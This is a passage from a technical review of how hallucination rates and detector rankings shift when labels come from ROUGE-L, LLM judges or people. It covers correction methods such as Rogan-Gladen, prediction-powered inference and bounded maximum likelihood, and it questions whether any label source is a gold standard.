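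Results from newer panels are also modest. Pombal and colleagues combined judges from five model families on the test with simple instructions. The panel was at least as accurate as its members, and it reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. Including good judges helped more than including judges from different families. Tamber and colleagues found that a vote among three judges often improved hallucination labels, but o3-mini alone did better on RAGTruth's question-answering items. They kept a single judge to save money.

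## What happens to published results when the labels change

Most readers care less about a single wrong label than about the results that depend on the labels, such as a model's hallucination rate or a claim that one detector beats another. Several groups have tested these results by keeping the same models and answers, replacing the source of the labels, and recalculating them.

### Labels based on word overlap

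Many papers on hallucination detectors took their labels from a formula rather than a judge. The usual one was ROUGE-L, which researchers had designed for scoring summaries. It finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference, with or without other words in between. If that series has $l$ words, the answer has $n$ and the reference has $m$, the usual version of the score is

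$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2l}{n+m}$$

Valjakka and colleagues list the rules that well-known detector papers used to label answers. One counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L was above 0.3, and others set the cutoff at 0.5. The paper that introduced the EigenScore detector used 0.5 and, as a separate check, a cutoff of 0.9 on a measure of similarity in meaning. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) report in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-4 for some labels and a word-overlap score with a cutoff of 0.3 for others.

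*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a correct answer that is labeled a hallucination. The question is when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, and the reference answer is "1813". A model answers, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." Only one of the twelve words matches the reference, so the answer scores 2/13, or about 0.15, which is below both the 0.3 and 0.5 cutoffs. With a one-word reference, a correct answer must have no more than five words to pass the 0.3 cutoff and no more than two to pass 0.5. The wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes", so it passes the lower cutoff.

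### Detectors scored against a judge

Janiak and colleagues measured how much changing the labels affects results. They had Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answer about 11,600 questions from NQ-Open (real Google searches), TriviaQA and SQuAD. They labeled each answer twice, once using ROUGE-L with a cutoff of 0.3 and once using GPT-4o mini, which compared the answer with the reference answer.

To decide which labels to trust, three people independently labelled 200 of Mistral's answers to NQ-Open questions, with a kappa of 0.799 between them. The published precision, recall and kappa imply these counts:

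| Label source | Flagged, of 70 hallucinated answers | Flagged, of 130 sound answers | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 67 | 24 | 0.72 |
| ROUGE-L | 67 | 100 | 0.14 |

Both label sources caught nearly all the hallucinations, but ROUGE-L also flagged most of the sound answers. By these counts, the two sources must have agreed on at least 70 of the 200 answers, although Janiak and colleagues describe the sample as answers on which the sources disagreed. Disagreements were still clearly overrepresented, so both sources probably do better on ordinary answers.

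Janiak and colleagues then scored the detectors against each set of labels. Perplexity and length-normalized entropy measure the uncertainty in a model's word predictions, while EigenScore, eRank and LogDet measure how varied its internal states were. The table gives AUROCs for Mistral's answers to NQ-Open and includes answer length as a crude detector for comparison.

| Detector | ROUGE-L labels | GPT-4o mini labels |
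|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalized entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 |

Semantic entropy, the method from *Nature*, rises from fifth place to first. Janiak and colleagues report in their abstract that perplexity's score drops by 45.9%, but they divided the difference by the lower score. Dividing by the original score, as is usual, gives 31%. Both percentages understate the loss, because an AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Perplexity's lead over chance shrank by about three quarters, from 0.352 to 0.084.

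This was the worst case. On Llama's answers to TriviaQA, perplexity scored higher with the judge's labels, at 0.789 instead of 0.733. The gaps tended to narrow when the prompt included five example questions with short answers. Semantic entropy's average drop on Mistral's answers, for instance, shrank from 0.070 to 0.018. The examples led the models to write answers more like the references, which removed some of the mismatch that ROUGE-L was penalizing.

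The table also includes answer length. Under ROUGE-L labels, a detector that only counted words would have beaten every published method. With the judge's labels, length lost most but not all of that advantage. When the prompt included examples, the average length of several answers to the same question had a mean AUROC of 0.713 for Mistral, compared with 0.732 for semantic entropy and 0.694 for EigenScore. Janiak and colleagues suggest that wrong answers are longer because a model that starts with a mistake tends to elaborate on it. The judge may also be harsher on long answers, as GPT-5 mini was in the shortening experiment by Valjakka and colleagues. Both explanations could be true, and the judge's labels alone aren't enough to tell them apart.

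### Errors that the labels and the detector share

Santilli and colleagues explain mathematically why some label errors ruin a comparison of detectors while others do no harm. Suppose first that the errors are unrelated to the detector's scores. Let $a$ be the share of answers labelled sound that really are sound, $b$ the share of answers labelled hallucinated that really are hallucinated, and $A$ the detector's true AUROC.

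An AUROC compares one answer from each group. With probability $ab$ both labels are right, and the detector puts the pair in the right order with probability $A$. With probability $(1-a)(1-b)$ both are wrong, and the chance of an apparently right order is $1-A$. Otherwise the two answers are really of the same kind, so the order is a coin toss. Adding these up and simplifying gives

$$\text{measured AUROC} = \frac{1}{2} + (a+b-1)\left(A - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

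Label errors shrink every detector's margin above chance by the same factor. If 90% of the labels in each group are right, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.74, and one of 0.70 as 0.66. The measured scores are too low, but the detectors stay in the same order as long as the test set is large enough and $a + b$ is greater than 1, where $a$ and $b$ are the shares of correct labels in the two groups.

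This does not hold if the label errors and the detector's scores have a common cause, such as answer length. ROUGE-L wrongly flags long answers as hallucinations, and some detectors also give long answers high scores. The clearest examples are detectors based on the probability of the whole answer, which tends to fall with each added word because it is a product of numbers below 1. A detector that gives long answers high scores gets credit for flagging sound answers that ROUGE-L mislabelled, while one that gives them low scores loses credit it deserves.

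In the results from Janiak and colleagues, ROUGE-L flagged 92.2% of Mistral's NQ-Open answers and the judge flagged 61.0%. If the judge is right, at most 66% of ROUGE-L's flags are correct. By the formula, if ROUGE-L's errors were unrelated to a detector's scores, even a perfect detector could score no more than about 0.83. Answer length scored 0.934, so if the judge is right, ROUGE-L's errors were related to answer length.

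Santilli and colleagues found the same problem in a larger comparison of eight detectors, using seven label sources, four models and four datasets. The ranking of the detectors changed with the label source. Measures of answer length were competitive under labels based on word overlap or similarity of meaning, but came last under labels from two language models, AlignScore (a small trained checker) and Qwen2.5 72B (with the judge prompt from Farquhar and colleagues). Length did better under the judge's labels in the other study. The difference may be because Santilli and colleagues asked for a single brief sentence, which leaves less room for answers to vary in length.

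They also had four people label each of 450 answers. The two language models agreed best with the human labels, followed by ROUGE-L recall, which divides the number of matching words by the length of the reference alone. The *Pride and Prejudice* answer gets full marks on this measure, but a model could exploit it by listing several possible answers. The human labels were also limited, because the labellers were told to decide whether an answer meant the same as the reference, accept extra information that didn't contradict it, and ignore their own knowledge. A correct answer with an invented date attached would often have passed.

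A better cutoff for ROUGE-L helps only a little. When Valjakka and colleagues chose cutoffs to match their human labels, the best values were between 0.03 and 0.10, far below the customary 0.3, and varied with the length of a model's answers. Even with these cutoffs, kappa with the human labels was only 0.35 to 0.47 on answers they had not used for tuning.

### What the judge's labels support

Janiak and colleagues treat GPT-4o mini's labels as the better standard, and their human study justifies preferring them to ROUGE-L's. That comparison is enough to conclude that ROUGE-L had exaggerated the performance of several detectors, because GPT-4o mini makes far fewer of the mistakes that reward long answers.

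The AUROC of 0.584 for perplexity under GPT-4's labels may still differ from the true value, because the judge also makes errors. It was wrong on 27 of the 200 answers, and random errors pull every score towards 0.5. At the error rates in that sample, a measured 0.729 for semantic entropy would correspond to a true value of about 0.82. This is probably an overcorrection, since the sample was unusually hard, and it assumes that the judge's errors are unrelated to the detector's scores. If the judge is also somewhat biased against long answers, part of the old distortion remains in the new results. The new ranking of detectors is therefore more believable than the old one, but small differences within it need to be checked with human labels.

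Santilli and colleagues also recommend judges, but they warn that a detector will look better than it is if it uses the same language model as the judge, because the two will tend to make the same mistakes. A similar risk arises for detectors trained on a judge's labels and then tested against that judge, like the probes in *HALP*, because they can learn to predict the judge's mistakes.

### Refusals

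As with SimpleQA, the treatment of refusals can affect which model looks better. Janiak and colleagues count refusals as hallucinations. *CHORD* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which studies detectors meant to work on models they were not trained on, labels an explicit "I don't know" as truthful.

Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions when its prompt included examples, and Mistral refused 117. These counts and the published accuracies determine the hallucination rate under each rule.

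| Labels | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 71.9% | 79.1% |
| GPT-4o mini, refusals count as hallucinated | 70.8% | 64.2% |
| GPT-4o mini, refusals count as sound | 51.6% | 61.0% |

Llama looks better under ROUGE-L, worse under the judge, and better again under the judge when refusals no longer count against it. The last two rows use the same verdicts from the same judge and differ only in how refusals are counted. The order reverses in the same way on SQuAD.

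A refusal meets the definition of factual correctness. Someone measuring how often a model gives useful answers can reasonably count refusals as failures, but should then call the result an error rate rather than a hallucination rate. Labeling refusals as hallucinations also affects detector scores. More than a quarter of Llama's "hallucinations" were refusals, which are easy to recognize from their wording, so a detector could earn a good part of its score without detecting any false claims.

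In Kulkarni and colleagues' comparison of metrics, Google's Gemma models often declined to answer. Refusing lowered their scores on a metric that compares the meaning of an answer with a source text, because a refusal doesn't resemble the source, but it raised their scores from the judge that Kulkarni and colleagues call GPT-4. The two metrics often suggested opposite conclusions about how much these models hallucinate.

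### Rates and rankings

Errors in individual labels can cancel out when a rate is calculated from them. With the factual-correctness prompt, GPT-5.4 disagreed with Valjakka and colleagues' human labeller on 33 of Gemma's 300 answers, but 16 of these were false positives and 17 were misses, so the hallucination rate differed by only a third of a percentage point. A ranking of models can also stay the same when the rates are badly wrong, provided they are wrong by similar amounts. The table gives the hallucination rates of the three models in that study, calculated from the published error counts.

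| Label source | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 38.0% | 44.7% | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.4, factual-correctness prompt | 37.7% | 47.0% | 58.7% |
| GPT-5.4, faithfulness prompt | 79.3% | 81.0% | 99.0% |
| ROUGE-L, tuned cutoffs | 31.3% | 30.3% | 28.0% |

The faithfulness prompt gives rates nearly double those from the human labels but ranks the models in the same order. ROUGE-L gives rates closer to the human ones but reverses the order. Its three rates are so close together that the reversal may be chance, but ROUGE-L does not show the 13-point difference between Gemma and Mistral found with the human labels.

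Rankings also held up fairly well in *FaithBench*. Bao and colleagues ranked ten models by human labels and compared that ranking with Vectara's automatic leaderboard. When both unwanted and questionable hallucinations are counted, the two rankings differ only by three swaps between neighbors, a rank correlation of 0.96. They agree this closely even though Vectara's own detectors had balanced accuracies between 49% and 56% on these summaries. This is probably because the leaderboard also includes many easier summaries, on which its detector is more accurate, and because models that do badly on those also do badly on the hard ones.

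The match is less secure than the correlation suggests. Each model appears to have 61 summaries, judging by the percentages, so one summary changes a model's rate by 1.6 percentage points, and some models ranked next to each other differ by only one summary. The leaderboard put 3 of the 45 pairs of models in the wrong order according to Bao and colleagues' labels, and 16 according to the majority labels of Tamber and colleagues.

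The definition of hallucination mattered as much as the label source. When only unwanted hallucinations are counted, Claude 3.5 Sonnet hallucinated in 49.2% of these deliberately difficult summaries and ranked fourth. When benign additions are counted too, its rate was 83.6% and it tied for seventh. Claude often added true or sensible background, which counts as hallucination only under the broader definition.

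The smallest effect is in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, where replacing the judge's labels with human ones on a sample of 521 fields moved overall accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points. This is little evidence that the judge is reliable, because its mistakes could hardly affect accuracy. Simple matching against databases had already settled 93.6% of the fields in the main test, and the judge only sorted the rest into three kinds of error: partly correct, taken from another paper, or fabricated. It had no option to mark a field as correct.

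Changing the labels did affect the kinds of error. The judge called 158 of the sampled fields fabricated, and the person called 112 fabricated. If only fabricated fields count as hallucinations, the rate for this sample is 29% lower with human labels. The comparison between models holds with either set of labels, because Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 finished in the same order when the study used only the fields that matching had settled. That check also rules out favoritism by the judge, another Gemini model, as the reason Gemini 3 Flash came first.

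## What an imperfect judge does to a hallucination rate

In those re-analyses, a judge's mistakes sometimes cancelled out and sometimes nearly doubled the measured hallucination rate. Both outcomes follow algebraically from the true hallucination rate, the judge's sensitivity (the share of hallucinated outputs it flags) and its specificity (the share of sound outputs it passes).

### The observed rate and its correction

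Let $h$ be the true hallucination rate, $Se$ the judge's sensitivity and $Sp$ its specificity. The judge flags some of the hallucinated outputs, which make up $h \cdot Se$ of the total, and wrongly flags some of the sound ones, which make up $(1-h)(1-Sp)$. The rate it reports is the sum:

$$p = h \cdot Se + (1-h)(1-Sp)$$

Suppose a model hallucinates in 5% of its answers, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. Of 1,000 answers, 50 are hallucinated, and the judge flags 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the other 950. The observed rate is therefore 13.5%, nearly three times the true rate, and about 70% of the flags are false positives. Yet the judge labels 89.5% of the answers correctly, which would look respectable in most comparisons with human labels.

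The formula can also be written as

$$p = (1-Sp) + h\,(Se+Sp-1)$$

so this judge would report 10% even for a model that never hallucinated. Its errors also shrink every improvement. If the model's developer halved the true rate to 2.5%, the observed rate would fall only from 13.5% to about 11.8%.

For this judge, the two kinds of error cancel only when the true hallucination rate is one third. The reported rate is too high when the true rate is below that and too low when it is above. In the study by Valjakka and colleagues, GPT-5.4's estimate of Gemma's hallucination rate was nearly exact because its errors almost cancelled at Gemma's true rate of about 38%. With the same error rates, GPT-5.4 would report about 12% for a model whose true rate was 5%.

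A judge's specificity matters more as models hallucinate less. On RAGTruth, GPT-6 Sol wrongly flagged far more sound responses as hallucinated than the decision model pplx did. If the true hallucination rate were 5% and both judges' error rates stayed the same, the measured rate would be about 32% with GPT-6 Sol and about 6.5% with pplx.

Anyone who knows the judge's error rates can solve the formula for the true rate:

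$$h = \frac{p+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}$$

In the example, this gives (0.135 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.035 / 0.70, or 5%. The denominator is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses at random. Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

When hallucinations are rare, the correction depends heavily on the specificity. If a researcher used a specificity of 0.89 instead of the true 0.90, the corrected rate would drop from 5% to 3.6%. Underestimating the sensitivity by the same 0.01 would raise the rate only from 5% to 5.1%.

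### A reversed ranking

Now suppose that a second model hallucinates in 8% of its answers, but writes tersely and so gives the judge fewer harmless details to flag by mistake. The judge's sensitivity is still 0.80, but its specificity on these answers is 0.97. It reports

$$0.08 \times 0.80 + 0.92 \times 0.03 \approx 9.2\%$$

The second model hallucinates 60% more than the first but appears to hallucinate about a third less. Labelling more answers would not help, because both observed rates would converge to these wrong values.

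The numbers are invented, but specificity can vary this much with answer length. In the experiment by Valjakka and colleagues, GPT-5 mini flagged fewer than half as many sound answers after they were shortened.

A judge that agrees closely with people can still rank two models in the wrong order. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge with agreement $r$ can misstate a model's score by as much as $1-r$ in either direction. If a researcher knows only that the judge agrees with people on 97% of each model's answers, the ranking of two models is certain only when their true hallucination rates differ by more than 6 percentage points, and leading models often differ by less.

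A judge that uses its own answers as the answer key can reverse a ranking. Suppose every question has two options, and some newer models correctly answer every question the judge does, plus a few more. The judge marks each of those extra correct answers as wrong, so a model 1 percentage point more accurate than the judge scores 99%, and one 5 points more accurate scores 95%.

Dorner and colleagues also simulated the opposite case, a judge that gave the correct label to only 60% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and a random wrong label to the rest. The ranking of models hardly changed, because the errors affected every model alike. A ranking therefore depends less on how often a judge errs than on whether it errs differently on different models.

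### Measuring the judge's error rates

Researchers rarely know a judge's sensitivity and specificity, so they have to estimate them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, do this with a calibration sample, a set of outputs that both people and the judge have labelled. The share of human-labelled hallucinations that the judge flags gives the sensitivity, and the share of human-labelled sound outputs that it passes gives the specificity. (Their paper treats a correct answer as the positive case, so what it calls sensitivity is specificity here, and the reverse.)

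The corrected rate then has three sources of uncertainty: the sample of outputs that only the judge labelled, the estimated sensitivity and the estimated specificity. If the judge labels $n$ outputs, and the calibration sample has $m_H$ hallucinated and $m_S$ sound outputs, the standard error is approximately

$$\frac{1}{Se+Sp-1}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{h^2\,Se(1-Se)}{m_H}+\frac{(1-h)^2\,Sp(1-Sp)}{m_S}}$$

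A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate. Lee and colleagues also adjust the interval slightly for limited sample sizes and cut it off at 0% and 100%. In their simulations with 1,000 judge-labelled answers and 200 calibration labels, this interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time, whatever that rate was, while an ordinary interval around the uncorrected rate almost never did.

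The intervals can be very wide. If the judge from the first example labels 10,000 answers, with a calibration sample of 100 hallucinated and 100 sound ones, the corrected rate is 5%, plus or minus about 8 percentage points. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity, so labeling more sound answers helps. Lee and colleagues propose a rule that uses a small pilot sample to determine how to divide the remaining labels. Here the split would be about 164 sound and 36 hallucinated answers, which would narrow the margin to about 6.4 points.

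If people labelled 200 randomly chosen answers and the researcher ignored the judge, the margin of error would be about 3 points. Using the judge makes the estimate worse, because measuring its false positives takes more labels than measuring the hallucinations directly.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge does better than the same number of human labels, assuming an unlimited supply of judge labels. For a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, their condition gives these ranges:

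| Sensitivity and specificity | True hallucination rates at which the corrected judge does better |
|---|---|
| 85% | none |
| 90% | 17% to 83% |
| 95% | 6% to 94% |
| 99% | 1% to 99% |

They estimated the error rates of seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, and none was good enough to improve on human labels alone, though Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. GPT-4.1 mini was good enough on AlpacaEval, where the comparisons are easier. Both tests measure preference, so they don't show which judges would be good enough for labeling hallucinations.

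Their paper mentions that about 200 calibration labels are enough for an interval less than 10 percentage points wide, but that figure comes from an extreme case. The judge in the example flags 70% of the answers, with sensitivity 0.70 and specificity 0.90, which makes the corrected hallucination rate 100%. Cutting the interval off at 100% removes about half of it. For the model with a true rate of 5%, an interval that narrow would take about 500 labels, divided equally.

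### Corrected rates below zero

If the calibration sample is too small, the correction can produce impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, Ravikumar (2026) asked four language models to recommend films, toys and local businesses. A recommendation counted as hallucinated if it was not in the catalog the model was supposed to choose from. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared each recommendation with eight similar catalog entries.

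On the film catalog, MovieLens, the judge's labels gave hallucination rates of 0.6%, 1.2%, 2.0% and 2.7%. After the correction, three of the four rates were below zero. Ravikumar blames the human labels, which included only 3 films that were not in the catalog.

The published figures imply that people labelled 43 film recommendations and that the judge made one mistake, flagging one of the 40 films that were in the catalog. That is a false-positive rate of 2.5%. Three of the four observed rates are lower than this, so subtracting the expected false positives makes them negative. With only 40 labels, the true false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to 13%.

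Ravikumar's choice of titles to label may have made this worse. Ravikumar stratified the sample by an earlier verdict on whether each title was in the catalog, which probably overrepresented titles flagged as missing. Such a sample exaggerates the false-positive rate unless the analysis corrects for it.

A much larger sample of human labels would fix the problem but remove the reason for using a judge. People would have to label about 1,500 sound outputs to measure a false-positive rate of 1% to within half a percentage point. If they labeled 1,500 randomly chosen outputs instead, they could measure a hallucination rate of 1% just as precisely without a judge. The correction was more useful on the toy catalog, where hallucinations were common. It widened the range of observed rates from 49–61% to 44–65%, and that catalog still had the most hallucinations.

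### Error rates that differ between models

To save money, a researcher might measure the judge's error rates on one model's answers and use them to correct the rates of several models. In the invented example, this would make the reversed ranking worse. With the judge's error rates on the first model's answers, the second model's corrected rate is (0.092 − 0.10) / 0.70, or about −1%, compared with 5% for the first.

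A shared correction can never repair a reversed ranking. It subtracts the same number from both observed rates and divides both by the same $J$, so the corrected difference is just the observed difference divided by $J$:

$$h_A - h_B = \frac{p_A - p_B}{J}$$

Since $J$ is less than 1, the correction enlarges the difference, whichever way it points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this failure in real data. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and Mistral Large judged whether the answers were correct. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals for the corrected figures.

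| | Math | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's labels, uncorrected | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Shared correction | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Separate correction for each model | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |

Gemma was better at biology, but the shared correction put it 33 points behind, with an interval entirely on the wrong side of zero. The judge's $J$ was 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. Dividing the uncorrected difference of −12.7 by 0.38 gives approximately the −33.0 in the table. Correcting each model separately produced an interval that was no longer entirely on the wrong side of zero, but it was too wide to be useful.

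Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each model and the difference in $J$ between models, both with confidence intervals. In biology, a researcher who did this would have seen a problem, because the difference was clearly not zero. But a shared correction can mislead even when the interval for the difference includes zero. This happened in math, where the correction produced a clear lead for Qwen although the models were practically tied. The check also requires human labels for each model, which removes much of the saving.

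### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan-Gladen correction uses human labels only to measure the judge's accuracy. Prediction-powered inference also uses them as direct evidence of the hallucination rate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed the method in *Prediction-powered inference* (2023) for scientists who have a few trusted measurements and many machine predictions.

To estimate a hallucination rate this way, a researcher has the judge label a large set of outputs. People and the judge both label a random sample of the same kind of outputs. The researcher subtracts the human rate from the judge's rate on that sample, then subtracts this gap from the judge's rate on the large set. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the gap the rectifier.

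Suppose the judge flags 13.5% of 10,000 answers. In a random sample of 400 others, it flags 54 (13.5%) and people find 20 hallucinations (5%). The gap is 8.5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 13.5% − 8.5% = 5%. The researcher doesn't need to calculate the judge's sensitivity or specificity.

The method gives valid confidence intervals with any predictor as long as the samples are random, but a bad predictor makes the intervals wider. In one test by Angelopoulos and colleagues, showing that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms took 189 human labels with the predictions and 449 without them. For a question about gene expression, the predictions reduced the number of labels needed only from 900 to 764.

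In the hallucination example, the simple version has a margin of error of about 3.1 percentage points, compared with 2.1 for the 400 human labels alone. It is less precise because the judge disagrees with people more often than the model hallucinates. A later version, PPI++, solves this by weighting the judge's labels by how closely they follow the human ones. If the judge's labels are no help in predicting the human ones, their weight is zero and the estimate uses only the human labels.

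In Fiedler's study, PPI++ with separate human labels for each model estimated the difference in math at −0.9 points, close to the true +0.3. In biology it got the direction right but estimated +14.9 points instead of +4.8, and its interval, from +5.9 to +23.7, did not include the true value.

Lee and colleagues point out that the standard form of prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the hallucination rate in the human-labelled sample differs from the rate in the large set. Suppose that the 400 labels came from an older model with a hallucination rate of 20%. The judge would report 24% for that model, a gap of 4 points. Subtracting 4 points from the new model's 13.5% would give 9.5%, not 5%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 5% if the judge's sensitivity and specificity were the same for both models, but Fiedler's results show that this assumption is risky. Angelopoulos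 and colleagues describe a variant of prediction-powered inference for such shifts.

### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues calculated that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it judges, no method of this kind can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many labels the judge provides.

The saving depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the judge's labels and the human ones. With unlimited judge labels, each human label becomes worth

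$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}, \qquad \text{where} \quad \rho^2 = \frac{J^2\,h(1-h)}{p(1-p)}$$

ordinary human labels. Dorner and colleagues proved that $\rho^2$ is at most one half if the judge agrees with people on at least 50% of the outputs, but on no larger a share than the model gets right. In terms of hallucination, the limit applies when the judge mislabels outputs at least as often as the model hallucinates. A model with a hallucination rate of 5% therefore needs a judge that is wrong on fewer than 5% of its outputs before a larger saving is even possible.

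The actual saving is often much smaller than the limit. The table applies the formula to the judge in the worked examples and to the two judges tested on RAGTruth, assuming their error rates stay constant when the hallucination rate changes.

| Judge | Value of one human label at a true rate of 5% | At a true rate of 35% |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 0.80, specificity 0.90 | 1.25 | 1.97 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 1.10 | 1.64 |
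| pplx | 1.50 | 2.01 |

If the true hallucination rate is 5%, unlimited labels from GPT-6 Sol would help no more than having people label another 10% of outputs.

In experiments, Dorner and colleagues found savings below the limit even in many cases where the limit did not apply. With GPT-4 as the judge on MT-Bench, the savings in human labels stayed below a factor of two for all six models. On MMLU, they exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On TruthfulQA, they stayed below a factor of two even when the strongest model in the test judged the weakest.

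The proof assumes yes-or-no labels, a random sample of human-labelled outputs, and an unbiased method, meaning one whose estimates are right on average. Dividing the outputs into groups and sampling each separately could get around the limit in groups where the judge is unusually good. When Dorner and colleagues divided MMLU into its 57 subjects and had Claude judge the weaker GPT-4, the value of a human label exceeded two in only six subjects.

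Researchers can also accept a small bias in return for more stable estimates. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the hallucination rate (or any other failure rate) and the judge's error rates together. They look for the values that make all the observed labels most probable. If $n_{ab}$ is the number of outputs with human label $a$ and judge label $b$, $P_{ab}$ is the probability of that combination, and the judge alone flags $k$ of $n$ further outputs, they maximize

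$$\sum_{a,b} n_{ab}\log P_{ab} + k\log p + (n-k)\log(1-p)$$

The method keeps the judge's error rates within bounds calculated from the human labels, normally ranges with a 75% probability of containing the true values. This prevents a small sample from producing implausible error rates. The method also keeps the hallucination rate between 0 and 1, so it cannot give a negative result like those for the film catalog.

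On tests with toxic comments and unsafe answers, the bounds reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%, roughly what 10% more human labels would achieve. When human labels were scarce, also grouping the outputs by the judge's confidence raised the reduction to about 30%. Shen and colleagues warn that bounds too narrow to include the true error rates cause a bias that more data won't remove. When failures are rare, a wrong bound on the false-positive rate distorts the result most. At a hallucination rate of 5%, it shifts the result 19 times as much as an equal error in the sensitivity bound.

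A judge most reduces the number of human labels needed when its task is easier than the model's. In the *HALP* study, GPT-4 had reference answers and was wrong on about 3% of the checked sample, much less often than the models it judged, so the limit of two did not apply. If about 11% of the answers were hallucinated, then by the formula each human label would have given as much information as roughly three to four labels used without the judge.

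## Whether GPT-4's labels, or anyone's, are a gold standard

All the corrections for a judge's errors treat human labels as the truth, and so do many researchers. Tamber and colleagues call human annotation the gold standard for hallucination detection, and *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* uses the same phrase for expert annotation in medicine. Anyone who scores a hallucination detector against GPT-4's labels is using those labels as the gold standard instead.

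### What a gold standard has to do

Medical researchers have dealt with this problem for much longer. To measure the accuracy of a new diagnostic test, they give patients both the new test and the best existing one, and count how often the results match. They often call the existing test a reference standard rather than a gold standard, because it can be wrong. A throat culture, for example, misses some strep infections. If a new rapid test correctly detects one of these, researchers who trust the culture will record a false positive.

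Errors in the reference labels can make a hallucination detector look worse or better than it is. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated, and that the labels have a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. They flag 90 hallucinated answers and 45 sound ones. Scored against these labels, a perfect detector would appear to catch only 90 of 135 hallucinations, or 67%, and to raise 10 false alarms. A detector that made the same 55 mistakes as the labels, and no others, would get a perfect score.

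A gold standard has to be both accurate and independent of whatever it checks. Medical researchers call it incorporation bias when the result of a new test helps decide the reference diagnosis, because the two will then agree more often than they should. A detector both trained and tested on GPT-4's labels has a similar advantage.

### The case for GPT-4

GPT-4's defenders can argue that it is more accurate than a typical human labeller, and not merely that it agrees with people. Suppose that every person is right equally often, that the judge is right with probability $r$, and that they all err independently. If two people agree on a share $A_{pp}$ of the items, and the judge agrees with a person on a share $A_{jp}$, then

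$$r = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{2A_{jp}-1}{2\sqrt{2A_{pp}-1}}$$

A judge that agrees with people as often as they agree with each other is then as accurate as they are, and one that agrees with them more often is more accurate. In MT-Bench, people agreed with each other 81% of the time and GPT-4 agreed with them 85% of the time, which would make a person right 89% of the time and GPT-4 94%. Those figures are for preferences, where being right can only mean agreeing with the majority, but the same reasoning applies to hallucination labels.

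GPT-4 also receives the same written instructions for every answer, while people get tired and may gradually change how they interpret a rule. Researchers with 80,000 answers to label rarely had the option of using a panel of careful experts. Their realistic alternatives to GPT-4 were word-overlap scores, which made far more mistakes in the comparison by Janiak and colleagues, or cheap human labels, which can be very poor.

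The argument from agreement holds only if people and GPT-4 make errors independently. If both accept the same plausible falsehood, the formula counts their shared mistake as evidence that both are accurate. Matching people also doesn't make a judge reliable if the people are unreliable themselves. In *Beyond Social Pressure*, Au and Noronha (2026) had GPT-4o judge whether language models had abandoned a position under philosophical pressure. On 30 items that two people had both labelled, GPT-4o's kappas with them were 0.405 and 0.469, and the kappa between the two people was 0.395. GPT-4o did as well as a person, but agreement was too low to treat its labels or theirs as the truth.

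### Mistakes in human labels

The best evidence that people also err is in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024). Nahum, Calderon and colleagues took 160 examples from each of four datasets in which people had labelled whether a text was consistent with a source. They had GPT-4, PaLM 2, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B relabel the examples, each with four prompts, and averaged the resulting probabilities. Two of the researchers then separately reviewed the examples on which the models contradicted the original label, without seeing either label, and afterwards discussed their disagreements.

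| Dataset | Task | Labels the models contradicted | Labels the reviewers found wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM | summaries | 39.4% | 16.9% |
| BEGIN | dialogue | 34.4% | 21.2% |
| VitaminC | fact verification | 17.5% | 8.1% |
| PAWS | paraphrases | 22.5% | 6.2% |

One source text in BEGIN describes Hillary Clinton as the Democratic nominee for president in 2016. The original label wrongly marks the response "She is the nominee in 2016" as inconsistent with that text. Kulkarni and colleagues took their human labels from BEGIN, so some of the errors they counted against GPT-4o mini may have been errors in the labels.

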